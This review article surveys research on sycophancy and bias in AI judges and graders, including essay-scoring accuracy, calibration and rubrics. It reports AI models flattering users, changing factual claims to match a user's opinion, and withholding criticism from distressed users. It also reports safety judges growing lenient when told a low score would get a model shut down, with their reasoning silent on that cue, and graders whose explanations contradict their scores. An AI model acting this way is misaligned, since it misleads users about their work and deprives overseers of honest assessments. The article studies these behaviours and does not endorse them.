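Steve Rathje and colleagues tested flattery more directly in 2025, in experiments that Batista and Griffiths summarise. After brief conversations with a sycophantic AI, people held more extreme views with more certainty and rated themselves as more intelligent. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the AI again. None of these experiments tested whether excess praise leads people to submit a draft too early, but users who feel more certain and capable are probably less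 likely to keep checking their draft.

User ratings are therefore a poor test of whether feedback is honest, and training on them can make a model more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, the company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

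## What changes an AI's verdict when the work stays the same?

A model may praise weak work because it misjudges the work, or because of something the user says about it. To separate the two, researchers keep the text fixed and change what the user says about it. An AI might read the bus essay both on its own and after "I'm really proud of this". If its verdict is reliably higher with the added sentence, the sentence must have raised it.

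Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, express this idea as a formula. For a single piece of work, an ideal judge would give:

verdict = f(Q(I, R))

R is the work, I is the instruction it has to satisfy, and Q is how well it does so. A real judge gives something closer to:

verdict = f(Q(I, R), Z, C)

Z stands for features of the work that don't matter to the task, such as needless length, and C for the surrounding context, including what the user says. If a change in Z or C systematically shifts the verdict while Q stays the same, the judge is biased. If the judge overlooks the missing cost paragraph no matter what the user says, it has made an error but isn't biased in this sense.

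One comparison isn't enough to show bias, because models often give the same work different scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) used seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, as graders. When the same model graded the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average.

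Repeating the test solves this problem. Suppose scores out of 10 vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5. A comparison of one score with the cue and one without would typically be off by about 0.7. With 152 scores of each kind, the difference between the averages would typically be off by much less:

0.5 × √(2 / 152) ≈ 0.06

### "I wrote this" and "I really like this"

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran the best-known test of this kind on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on maths solutions, poems and short arguments, then asked again after adding "I really like the argument", "I wrote the argument", or a sentence saying that the user disliked it or hadn't written it.

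GPT-4 read the comments in pairs and chose the more positive one. The measure, feedback positivity, is the share of passages for which the comment with the cue won:

feedback positivity = passages where the cue made the comment more positive / all passages

A cue with no effect should score about 50%, since GPT-4 had to choose one comment from each pair. If "I really like it" scored 80% and "I really dislike it" scored 30%, the 50-point gap would show how much the user's stated opinion changed the model's feedback.

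The assistants were often more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. In one example, the user's opinion changed Claude 2's claims about physics as well as its tone. When the user liked an argument about why the sun looks white from space, Claude called it strong and confirmed its premise that sunlight contains all visible colours. When the user disliked the argument, Claude called the premise flawed and denied that sunlight is a true mix of those colours.

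Feedback positivity shows how often comments become warmer, but not how much warmer. A model that added "Lovely poem!" to otherwise identical comments could score close to 100%. The measure therefore can't show whether "I wrote this" would turn a failing grade into a pass.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in the human ratings that companies use to train assistants. In 15,000 pairs of replies, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

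*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that feedback positivity for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 49.4%, and that two prompts warning against sycophancy lowered it to 25.3% and 34.9%. The paper counts lower scores as better, but under the metric's original definition, a score well below 50% means that comments are more negative than they would be without the cue. The warnings may therefore have made the model harsh instead of neutral.

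### Newer models and the wording of the question

Newer models still respond to what users say they want, though most recent tests involve decisions or questions with right answers. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in a simulated teaching setting. The accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, rose by 14.7 points when a student mentioned the right answer and fell by 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one. The larger models' accuracy changed less.

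*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave users more points in favour of their initial leaning than against it, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Some of those leanings were presumably sensible, so some of the extra support was deserved.

The exact wording of a question can affect an AI's verdict more than the preference the question expresses. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about each in turn, so a model's own preference cancelled out.

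On average, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, to "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41% of the time, and to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question raised agreement by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often than usual after "right?" but 48 points more often after "I've settled on Luna".

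In Parikh's results, models seem to have resisted "right?" because of the wording itself rather than because the user wanted approval. If the wish for approval had been the reason, they should also have resisted "I've settled on it". With drafts, "This is ready, right?" might get a more sceptical answer than "I've decided to send this. Is it ready?", although Parikh didn't test essays.

Parikh also shows that the measured effect of "right?" depends on the neutral question used as the baseline. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points. The drop was 1.4 points when the neutral question named both cats and 17.0 when it was "Should I go with Luna?" A fixed-text experiment measures the difference between two prompts, so changing the baseline can make the same model look more or less biased.

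### A name on the file

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tests something closer to grading real drafts. Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four unpublished documents from 0 to 10. Each document appeared under six filenames. One named no author, two named people, and three named AI models. Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

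A filename typically changed the score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. A user who asked once wouldn't notice this, since a single score often varied by more than that. But within one document, the best and worst labels for Claude differed by as much as 0.85 points.

The direction of the name's effect also changed from one document to the next. Gemini scored documents "from Chen" only 0.05 points lower on average than documents "from Sergey", but it scored Chen 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. A judge can therefore look almost fair on average and still treat individual writers differently because of their names.

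*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in research proposals. Labels saying who had written a proposal shifted its scores, and feasibility scores moved in the opposite direction from the others. The actual author made no significant difference.

### Telling the judge what will happen next

A user might add that a job depends on the essay. In April 2026, Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested a related cue in *Context Over Content*, using AI judges to decide whether other models' replies were safe. They fixed a set of 1,520 replies in advance, including clearly acceptable replies, refusals, openly harmful replies and borderline ones, such as a description of dangerous chemical reactions without safety advice.

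Three judges evaluated each of 1,520 replies under four prompts, giving 18,240 verdicts. One prompt was neutral, and each of the others added a consequence. In the first, low-scoring models would need retraining; in the second, they would be shut down; and in the third, high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

The borderline replies moved most. The table shows the percentage of them that each judge called unsafe, for two of the three collections.

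| Judge and collection | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

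Every judge became more lenient on HarmBench, whichever consequence it was told about. The largest shift was 9.8 points, when DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to wide release. It should have become stricter, because passing a harmful model does more damage if millions of people will use it. But the same sentence made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter on WildGuard, so the 9.8-point shift isn't typical.

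Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across these two collections, but their detailed results average 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the judge and the cue. All nine averages are still shifts towards leniency. In an exception from the third collection, of ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 was stricter when the prompt mentioned a shutdown, calling 66% of refusals unsafe compared with 55% under the neutral prompt.

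DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences. If that is right, someone reading the reasoning couldn't tell that the cue had affected the verdict. But the keywords included "consequence", "production" and "I need to be careful", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero may mean that the search didn't work properly. The judges were also open models that were already old by late 2026.

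### When someone else has already given a verdict

The cues so far have mostly made judges more lenient. A claim that the work has failed can make them harsher, even when they can check it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and open files to see whether another AI had completed a task. The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

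Brown and colleagues had each AI judge assess a piece of work three times and took the majority verdict. They then added a note in which a "domain expert" confidently stated the opposite verdict, and had the judge assess the work three more times. Separate automatic checks established which verdict was correct. Depending on the judge and the tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

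In one case, an AI had to copy 200 customer records into a database. An AI judge found all 200 and passed the work with 99% confidence. When given an expert's note saying the work had failed, the judge found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and failed the work. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

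An expert's opinion is evidence, so a judge shouldn't necessarily ignore it. But it has to weigh that opinion against its own findings. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that the copying succeeded, and the expert is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the judge. The odds of success before the note are 99 to 1. A claim of failure is nine times as likely if the work failed as if it succeeded, so the odds become:

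99 / (1 × 9) = 11 to 1

The judge should still be about 92% sure that the work succeeded. The expert would have to be right more than 99% of the time to justify changing the verdict.

In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues varied the wording of the note. A note that asserted a fault shifted the judge's verdict far more than one that asked it to check for the fault. Confident wording had more effect than "might", and a note attributed to a domain expert had more effect than one attributed to an earlier AI judge. Naming a source without stating a verdict had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

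For the bus essay, it is therefore safer to write "Please check whether I've answered the cost objection" than "My tutor says I haven't answered the cost objection". Both direct the AI to the same paragraph, but the second also gives it a verdict.

Claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of software repairs, perhaps because a judge is less likely to reject code that passes its tests. So a user who mentions that "a reviewer said this still isn't ready" might get new objections to a finished essay. Warning models only against flattery wouldn't prevent this, because the model's mistake would be judging too harshly.

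Brown and colleagues added an instruction not to defer to any earlier verdict. For Sonnet 4.6, this cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected from 30% to 12%. Suppose the judge would assess 80 of 100 pieces of work correctly without the note. The note alone would spoil about 14 correct verdicts and fix 6 wrong ones. With the instruction added, the note would spoil 4 and fix about 2. The instruction helps overall, but it also makes the judge ignore some good advice.

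### How the user is feeling

Users sometimes mention that they're having a bad week, and some assistants remember it for later conversations. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this information affects what models criticise. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 about unpopular opinions.

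The models commented on each post about a conflict twice, first as if an unnamed third person had written it and then as if the user had. When Claude had criticised the third person's behaviour, it withheld that criticism from the user 27.7% of the time. Llama did so 46.3% of the time, and the other models were in between. The models rarely criticised the user for behaviour they had not criticised in the third person.

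The two versions differ in more than authorship. The third-person version included an instruction to comment on the narrator's behaviour, while the user's version contained only the post. Some models may have withheld a judgement partly because nobody had explicitly asked for one.

The test of emotion is cleaner, because Li and colleagues kept the user's post the same and added only a description of how the user had been feeling. On average, models withheld criticism more often when the user was described as lonely (by 12.9 percentage points), distressed (10.3) or joyful (7.8). Since joy had an effect too, sympathy can't be the whole explanation. Claude's rate changed little when the description came from the system's instructions, but rose by 16 points when users said directly that they were distressed.

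With the opinion posts, models often avoided the question instead of agreeing. GPT-4o stopped taking a position on many opinions it had previously rejected. It did this 57.9 percentage points more often for distressed users, though that figure is based on fewer than 40 posts. If the same thing happened with the bus essay, the AI might talk warmly about why public transport matters and never mention the missing paragraph. Nothing it said would be false, but the user would be no closer to knowing whether the essay was ready.

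An AI can reasonably respond to distress with a gentler tone, and Li and colleagues tried to separate tone from judgement. A reply can be both kind and clear, as in "I'm sorry it's been a hard week. The cost paragraph is still missing, and I'd start there."

### "First draft" and "I worked hard on this"

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that adds "first draft", "final draft" or "I worked hard on this" to the same text and measures how an AI's verdict changes. Popov added "_v2" to filenames in a second study of 90 AI-written texts, but gave no separate estimate of its effect. The FEEDTYPE study told models what stage each essay had reached, but the essays also changed between stages.

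*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compares the initial drafts and final published versions of real conference papers. A model gave both versions almost the same scores. The revisions may have been too small to deserve a higher score, or the model may have missed the improvements. Because the text differed between versions, the comparison doesn't show how the word "draft" affects a score.

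Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a model the same essays with no label, with "first draft", with "final draft" and with "I worked on this all weekend", repeating each version many times. They should ask for a verdict against a named standard separately from asking for advice, because a stage label is a good reason to change the advice. A higher score with "first draft" would mean the model was making allowances that an editor wouldn't make, while a higher score with "final draft" would mean it was treating the user's plans as a sign of quality.

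### Which context should count?

To judge an essay fairly, an AI needs to know what the essay is for. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the purpose and audience belong to I, the instruction the work must satisfy. Changing them changes Q, so a different verdict is correct. The user's mood belongs to C and shouldn't affect the judgement of quality, though it can affect the rest of the reply.

| What the user adds | Should it change the judgement of quality? | What else can it change? |
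|---|---|---|
| "It's for a newspaper" | Yes, because it sets the standard | The next step |
| "The readers are ten years old" | Yes, because clear writing for them is different | The choice of examples |
| "This is a first draft" | No | Whether to discuss ideas before wording |
| "I worked on this all weekend" | No | Whether to acknowledge the effort separately |
| "I've been feeling lonely" | No | The tone |
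| "My job depends on this" | No | How carefully to check before approving it |
| "My tutor says it's ready" | Only as far as the tutor's opinion is good evidence | Which parts to check again |

An AI can reasonably choose different comments for a draft than for a finished essay, but the essay's quality is the same whichever the user calls it. Likewise, an essay the user is "only showing to a friend" can be ready sooner, but it is no better written.

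High stakes can also change the decision without changing the quality of the work. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the AI should require stronger evidence before approving the work. The judges in Gupta and colleagues' experiment mostly did the reverse when they read that their verdicts mattered.

Someone else's earlier verdict is the hardest case, because it may reflect information the AI lacks. If a tutor has said the bus essay is ready, the AI has a reason to look again at the cost objection, but the paragraph answering it is still missing. If the newspaper's editor has agreed to print the essay, though, it is good enough for that newspaper, even if the AI is right that the argument is weak.

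## How accurate are AI grades, and what does a rubric correct?

AI grades tend to be closest to human grades when the work is average, and furthest off when it is very good or very bad. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested models on 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The students had read source texts and argued about topics such as driverless cars and car-free cities, and human raters had given each essay a single score from 1 to 6. Eighteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored the essays with the same official rubric but saw no sample essays. Four proprietary Claude models scored only the first 50.

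### Measuring agreement with human raters

The open-weight models gave exactly the same score as the humans for 36% to 49% of the essays, and came within one point for 82% to 95%. Coming within one point was easy on these essays because the humans gave 85% of them a 2, 3 or 4. A program that gave every essay a 3 would do it 85% of the time.

Essay-scoring researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which allows for agreement by chance:

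QWK = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

The differences between scores are squared, so a score that is two points off counts four times as much as one that is one point off. To find the disagreement expected by chance, researchers pair every human score with every model score, as if the model's scores had been assigned to the essays at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a program that gives every essay a 3 gets 0.

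Suppose humans score four essays 1, 2, 4 and 5, and two models are each one point out on every essay:

| | Scores | Average squared disagreement | Expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Compressed model | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |

Subtracting one point corrects every score from the lenient model. No adjustment that simple corrects the compressed model's scores, because it gave the second and third essays the same score although the humans put them two points apart. The QWK figure alone doesn't show which kind of error a model makes.

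The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, and the worst scored 0.268. Researchers often want at least 0.70 before a scoring system goes into use, and human raters agree with each other at 0.745 on this collection. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 0.499.

The strongest proprietary models did better on the 50 essays they graded. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about as high as human raters. But the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 ran from 0.59 to 0.85, which overlaps the intervals of the best open-weight models. Humans gave a 5 or 6 to only 7% of the full collection, so a sample of 50 would typically contain three or four such essays, too few to show how these models treat excellent work.

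### Weak essays score too high and strong essays too low

All 18 open-weight models showed score compression, crowding their scores into the middle of the scale. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the total. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to those that humans scored 1.

Part of that gap would appear with any second grader. An essay that gets a 6 has probably had some luck with its rater, so another rater would on average score it a little lower. The average human score was about 2.94. Treating the human agreement of 0.745 as a correlation, a rough estimate of what a second human would give the 6s is:

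2.94 + 0.745 × (6 − 2.94) ≈ 5.2

The same calculation gives about 1.5 for essays with a score of 1. The models' averages are much closer to the middle than that, although only ten essays in the sample had a 6.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for this kind of luck directly. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays. Two trained raters had scored each English essay, so Sunkavalli grouped those essays by one rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater. Compression was clear in two of the four sets of essays and absent in a third. In the fourth, a set of long narratives, the pattern was reversed. So compression is common, but it depends on the kind of writing and the scale.

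It also affects university work. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, where 70 out of 100 earns a First, the highest class. On average, the combined AI mark was 11.6 points too high for assignments that humans had marked below 50, 11.9 points too low for Firsts, and only 1.7 points too low for assignments that humans had marked from 60 to 64. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the AI marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. Each assignment had one final human mark, so luck may explain some of this too.

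Compression can hide a writer's progress. Suppose the bus essay deserves a 2 without its cost paragraph and a 5 after a thorough revision. A grader that compresses scores might give it a 3 and then a 4, so the user would see only a third of the improvement. The 3 would also make the first draft look closer to acceptable than it was.

To counter compression, Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid the middle of the scale, but this made none of the three more accurate and made Claude slightly less accurate. Averaging the models' marks didn't remove the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. If a user takes the bus essay to a second AI and gets the same middling mark, the agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the mark is right.

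### Some models are lenient and others are harsh

Every model that Rangel and Davalos tested in full compressed the scores, but the direction of average bias differed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored essays 0.28 points too high on average, while gpt-oss-20b scored them 0.49 points too low. Twelve of the 18 models scored essays lower than the human raters did overall. Kimi-K2.6 was off by only 0.01 points on average, but it still overrated weak essays and underrated strong ones, so an average near zero can result from errors that cancel out.

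How AI grades compare with human grades also depends on the task. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), every model gave research proposals higher average scores than human reviewers did, again with less spread.

Sunkavalli found much larger differences between models on the Brazilian essays, which are scored out of 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they may not match the official exam standard. But the 219-point gap between the two models doesn't depend on the human scores, because both models graded the same essays.

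The correlation between each model's scores and the human scores was similar for all 12 models, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation mainly measures whether a model ranks essays in a similar order to the human graders, so it can miss large differences in harshness. A teacher who chose between these models by correlation could end up with either a lenient or a very harsh one.

Severity can also change when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the essays 133 points less on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave them 125 points more than Nova Lite. If Sonnet 4.5 scored a student's draft and Sonnet 4.6 scored the revision, the score might fall even though the essay had improved. Asking the same model several times wouldn't reveal this, because averaging its scores makes them steadier but no less harsh.

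### Calibrating AI scores with human ones

Calibration compares a model's scores with human scores for the same work, then uses the relationship between them to adjust the model's scores for new work. The simplest version corrects for the model's average error. If a model scores essays 10 points lower on average than a teacher did, the teacher can add 10 points to its scores for new essays.

Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays with a pass mark of 600. Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays with human scores, it wrongly failed only 10% but wrongly passed 16%. The model still got 26% of the pass-or-fail decisions wrong, because calibration moved every score by the same amount and couldn't correct its judgement of individual essays.

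Raising or lowering every mark by the same amount can't undo compression either, since weak and strong essays need changes in opposite directions. Corsi and colleagues tried stretching the models' marks to match the spread of human marks. This raised QWK but increased the average error, because stretching the marks also enlarges the errors in them.

Rangel and Davalos used a more flexible method. They averaged the scores of the three best open-weight models and combined that average with the essay's length. In one run, with 100 essays for calibration, the formula was:

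s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra word count for less as the essay gets longer. To convert the result, s, into a score from 1 to 6, the method also learns five cut-points, in this case 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. An essay starts with a score of 1 and gains a point for each cut-point that s exceeds.

One essay had 610 words, and all three models gave it a 3:

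s = −6.91 + 0.57 × 3 + 1.39 × ln(610) ≈ 3.71

Rangel and Davalos report 3.68, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in the printed formula. Either figure exceeds three cut-points but not the fourth, so the essay's final score is 1 + 3 = 4. The human score was 5, so calibration halved the error.

After calibration on 100 essays, the method reached an average QWK of 0.758 on the rest, slightly above the human figure of 0.745. It gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that humans had scored that high, compared with 9% for the best model without calibration.

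Much of that gain came from counting words. Calibrating the three models' scores without length gave a QWK of only 0.621, while using length without any model scores gave 0.688, higher than any open-weight model's original scores on the full sample. The formula also didn't always work well on a new topic. When Rangel and Davalos fitted it on six topics and tested it on car-free cities, the topic closest to the bus essay, QWK was 0.63, compared with 0.70 for an uncalibrated model.

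### Why length is poor advice for a writer

Both humans and models gave longer essays higher scores, but length correlated much more strongly with the human scores. The models overrated the shortest fifth of essays (up to 234 words) by about half a point and underrated the longest fifth (at least 478 words) by 0.78 points.

The difference has two likely causes. Students with more to say tend to write more, so length is a rough sign of a well-developed argument. Human raters may also reward length for its own sake. These data can't separate the two, and a model that gives length less weight may be following the rubric more closely than the humans did.

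The calibration formula works with either explanation because it only has to predict the human score. But it can change an essay's score when the argument hasn't changed. If the writer of the 610-word essay padded it to about 820 words by repeating points, and the three models still gave it a 3, the formula would now give it a 5. If the writer instead cut it to 300 words without losing any of the argument, the formula would give it a 3.

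Adding a paragraph on cost would improve the bus essay and repeating the case for free buses would make it worse, but the formula treats both as added length. A school could use length to estimate how human raters would score a large batch of essays, but it shouldn't give students the formula as advice. Rangel and Davalos also recommend against using length to score essays when the result has serious consequences.

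AI grades may depend partly on surface features of the writing. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, vocabulary and sentence complexity. These features, along with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. More complex, harder-to-read sentences went with higher AI marks but had no detectable link with human ones. The complex sentences may not have caused the higher marks, but a higher AI mark doesn't necessarily mean a stronger argument.

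### Grading without the criteria or the answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which parts of a rubric matter by removing first the criteria and levels, then the reference answer as well. The six judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They graded answers the same models had written to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams.

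Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly:

reliability = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between judges + leftover variation)

The measure of agreement between judges is 1 if they all agree on every answer, and close to 0 if an answer's score depends mostly on who grades it. It can fall because the judges disagree more, or because each judge gives the different answers more similar scores.

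Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric. When Lin removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer, reliability was 0.888 and scores rose by only 1.6% of full marks. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, or nearly two marks on a 25-mark question.

The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer. On a maths question, the judges still separated the six models' answers as well as before. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between the scores shrank to about a third of their former size. A judge that can't work out what a complete answer contains may fail to detect omissions, which would also explain the higher scores.

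The AI judges in Lin's study gave blank answers zero and the official answers nearly full marks, so they could recognise both extremes. But the study had no human raters, and agreement between AI judges doesn't show that a teacher would agree with them. The study also used answers from capable models instead of students.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that a reference answer matters. The study used a computer-vision exam from KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, where two people had graded each of the 570 students' programs out of 35. Gemini Flash-Lite's grades were on average 1.78 marks too low with a reference solution and 3.30 marks too high without one. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of marks changed the typical size of its errors by no more than 0.12 marks.

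Qwen2.5-Coder-32B graded more accurately without the solution, perhaps because it had been marking down programs that solved the problem differently. On a second exam, removing the solution made almost no difference to its accuracy.

### What this means for a draft with no right answer

The bus essay has no official answer, because people can write good essays for free buses, against them, or for making them free only for some passengers. Judging the draft is therefore closer to Lin's condition with no reference answer, which is a reason to expect less consistent and more generous scores. But the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for an essay.

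Three of Lin's 12 questions were writing tasks for which the exam board publishes no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with only the question and the essay. The six models' essays got almost the same scores under every condition, even with a rubric that had 26 levels. Without human scores, we can't know whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish good prose from excellent prose.

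An AI can still replace part of the missing answer with things it can check. For the bus essay, it could list what a newspaper reader would expect, such as a clear proposal, reasons for it, and a reply to the objection about cost. It could point to the sentence that meets each expectation, or say that none does. This would catch the missing paragraph, but it wouldn't show whether the finished essay was persuasive.

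Sample essays can also show what each score means. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), showing a model two essays at each of six score levels raised its QWK from 0.566 to 0.717. Using two samples for each score also meets Sadler's objection to relying on a single example.

### Do longer rubrics help?

A holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric produces separate scores for features such as grammar and organisation. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared prompts that included the full rubric with short prompts that gave only the scale and, for analytic scoring, the feature names. They used older open-weight models, including Llama 3.1. The full rubric helped with holistic scoring, but short prompts usually worked better for analytic scoring.

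Two other studies suggest that extra detail in a rubric can be useless or harmful. *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) compared grading of essays for IELTS, an English-language exam, with and without detailed explanations of the official criteria. Corsi and colleagues gave their models either no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.

| Study | Type of grading | Change to the prompt | Result |
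|---|---|---|---|
| Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | One overall score | Added full rubric text | QWK rose from 0.533 to 0.601 |
| Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Six separate scores | Added full rubric text | QWK fell from 0.321 to 0.235 |
| *Learning to Grade Efficiently* | IELTS essays | Removed detailed explanations | QWK rose from 0.485 to 0.566 |
| Corsi and colleagues | Undergraduate assignments | Added full rubric | No model improved, and Gemini's average error grew by 1.26 points |

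Long instructions may distract a model or encourage it to look for faults under every heading. But human graders don't always follow their own rubrics closely, and these studies count a model as accurate when it matches the humans. So a model that applied every line of a rubric could agree less with graders who went by their overall impression.

A rubric also has uses that QWK doesn't measure. Writers can learn the standard from it, which was Sadler's first condition for improvement, and it gives them something specific to dispute if they think the AI is wrong.

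Scores for individual traits need particular care because some can be much less accurate than others. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored essays by English learners only 0.12 points too low for cohesion on a five-point scale, but 1.04 points too low for grammar. A writer who trusted those scores might spend time correcting verbs and leave a gap in the argument.

The separate scores may also mostly repeat one overall impression, as they did in the JorGPT study. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for a cause inside 25 small models not trained to follow instructions. They found internal patterns associated with qualities such as grammar and vocabulary, and changed those patterns while the model scored an essay with a known weakness. Changing the vocabulary pattern moved the score of an essay with bad grammar about as much as changing the grammar pattern did.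 In Sunkavalli's tests, asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the overlap between scores. Human raters' scores overlap too, and Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the models' scores overlapped more.

### Telling the AI to be strict

Habibullah and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models and several proprietary ones to see whether telling an AI to be strict makes its grading less generous. Their normal prompt asked the model to act as a strict but fair teaching assistant. The strict version asked for a harsh one, told it to give the lowest mark it could defend for incomplete or faulty work, and added: "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

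On the computer-vision exam, the two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average. With the strict preamble, 14 of the 17 open-weight models were at least 8 marks away from the average human grade, and three of those gave grades too low to be useful. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B averaged 0.00 out of 35 and GLM-4 9B averaged 0.56, compared with about 26 for the human graders.

The two rules about withholding credit caused most of the damage. When Habibullah and colleagues changed "harsh" to "fair" but kept the rules, Mistral still gave almost no marks. When they kept the harsh description but removed the rules, the average error of the three models they tested changed by less than two marks. The rule against partial credit alone made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral stop grading. None of the models ran the students' programs, so they also had to guess which worked.

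Some models' explanations contradicted their scores. Habibullah and colleagues checked the submissions that two models had given zero, and found that the explanation listed partial credit in 20% of cases for one model and 43% for the other. A student who read only the explanation would think they had earned some marks.

The proprietary models also became harsher, but they continued to grade. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17. Many of the open-weight models were old or small by late-2026 standards, so a current leading model is unlikely to give a row of zeros, though its grades would probably still be less accurate.

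On a second exam, in machine learning, the same preamble made ten open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had graded that exam too generously with the normal prompt, so grading more harshly offset some of the error. The strict preamble lowered the grades without making the models better at telling good work from bad.

Asking for severity hardly changes the grades that other models give. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on Estonian trial exam essays. GPT-4.1 scored 12th-grade essays 4.68 points too high out of 27, and telling it not to be lenient reduced the error only to 4.27. That prompt was milder than the strict preamble, so the two results don't conflict. Still, a user can't tell from a prompt's wording alone how much it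 will change the grades.

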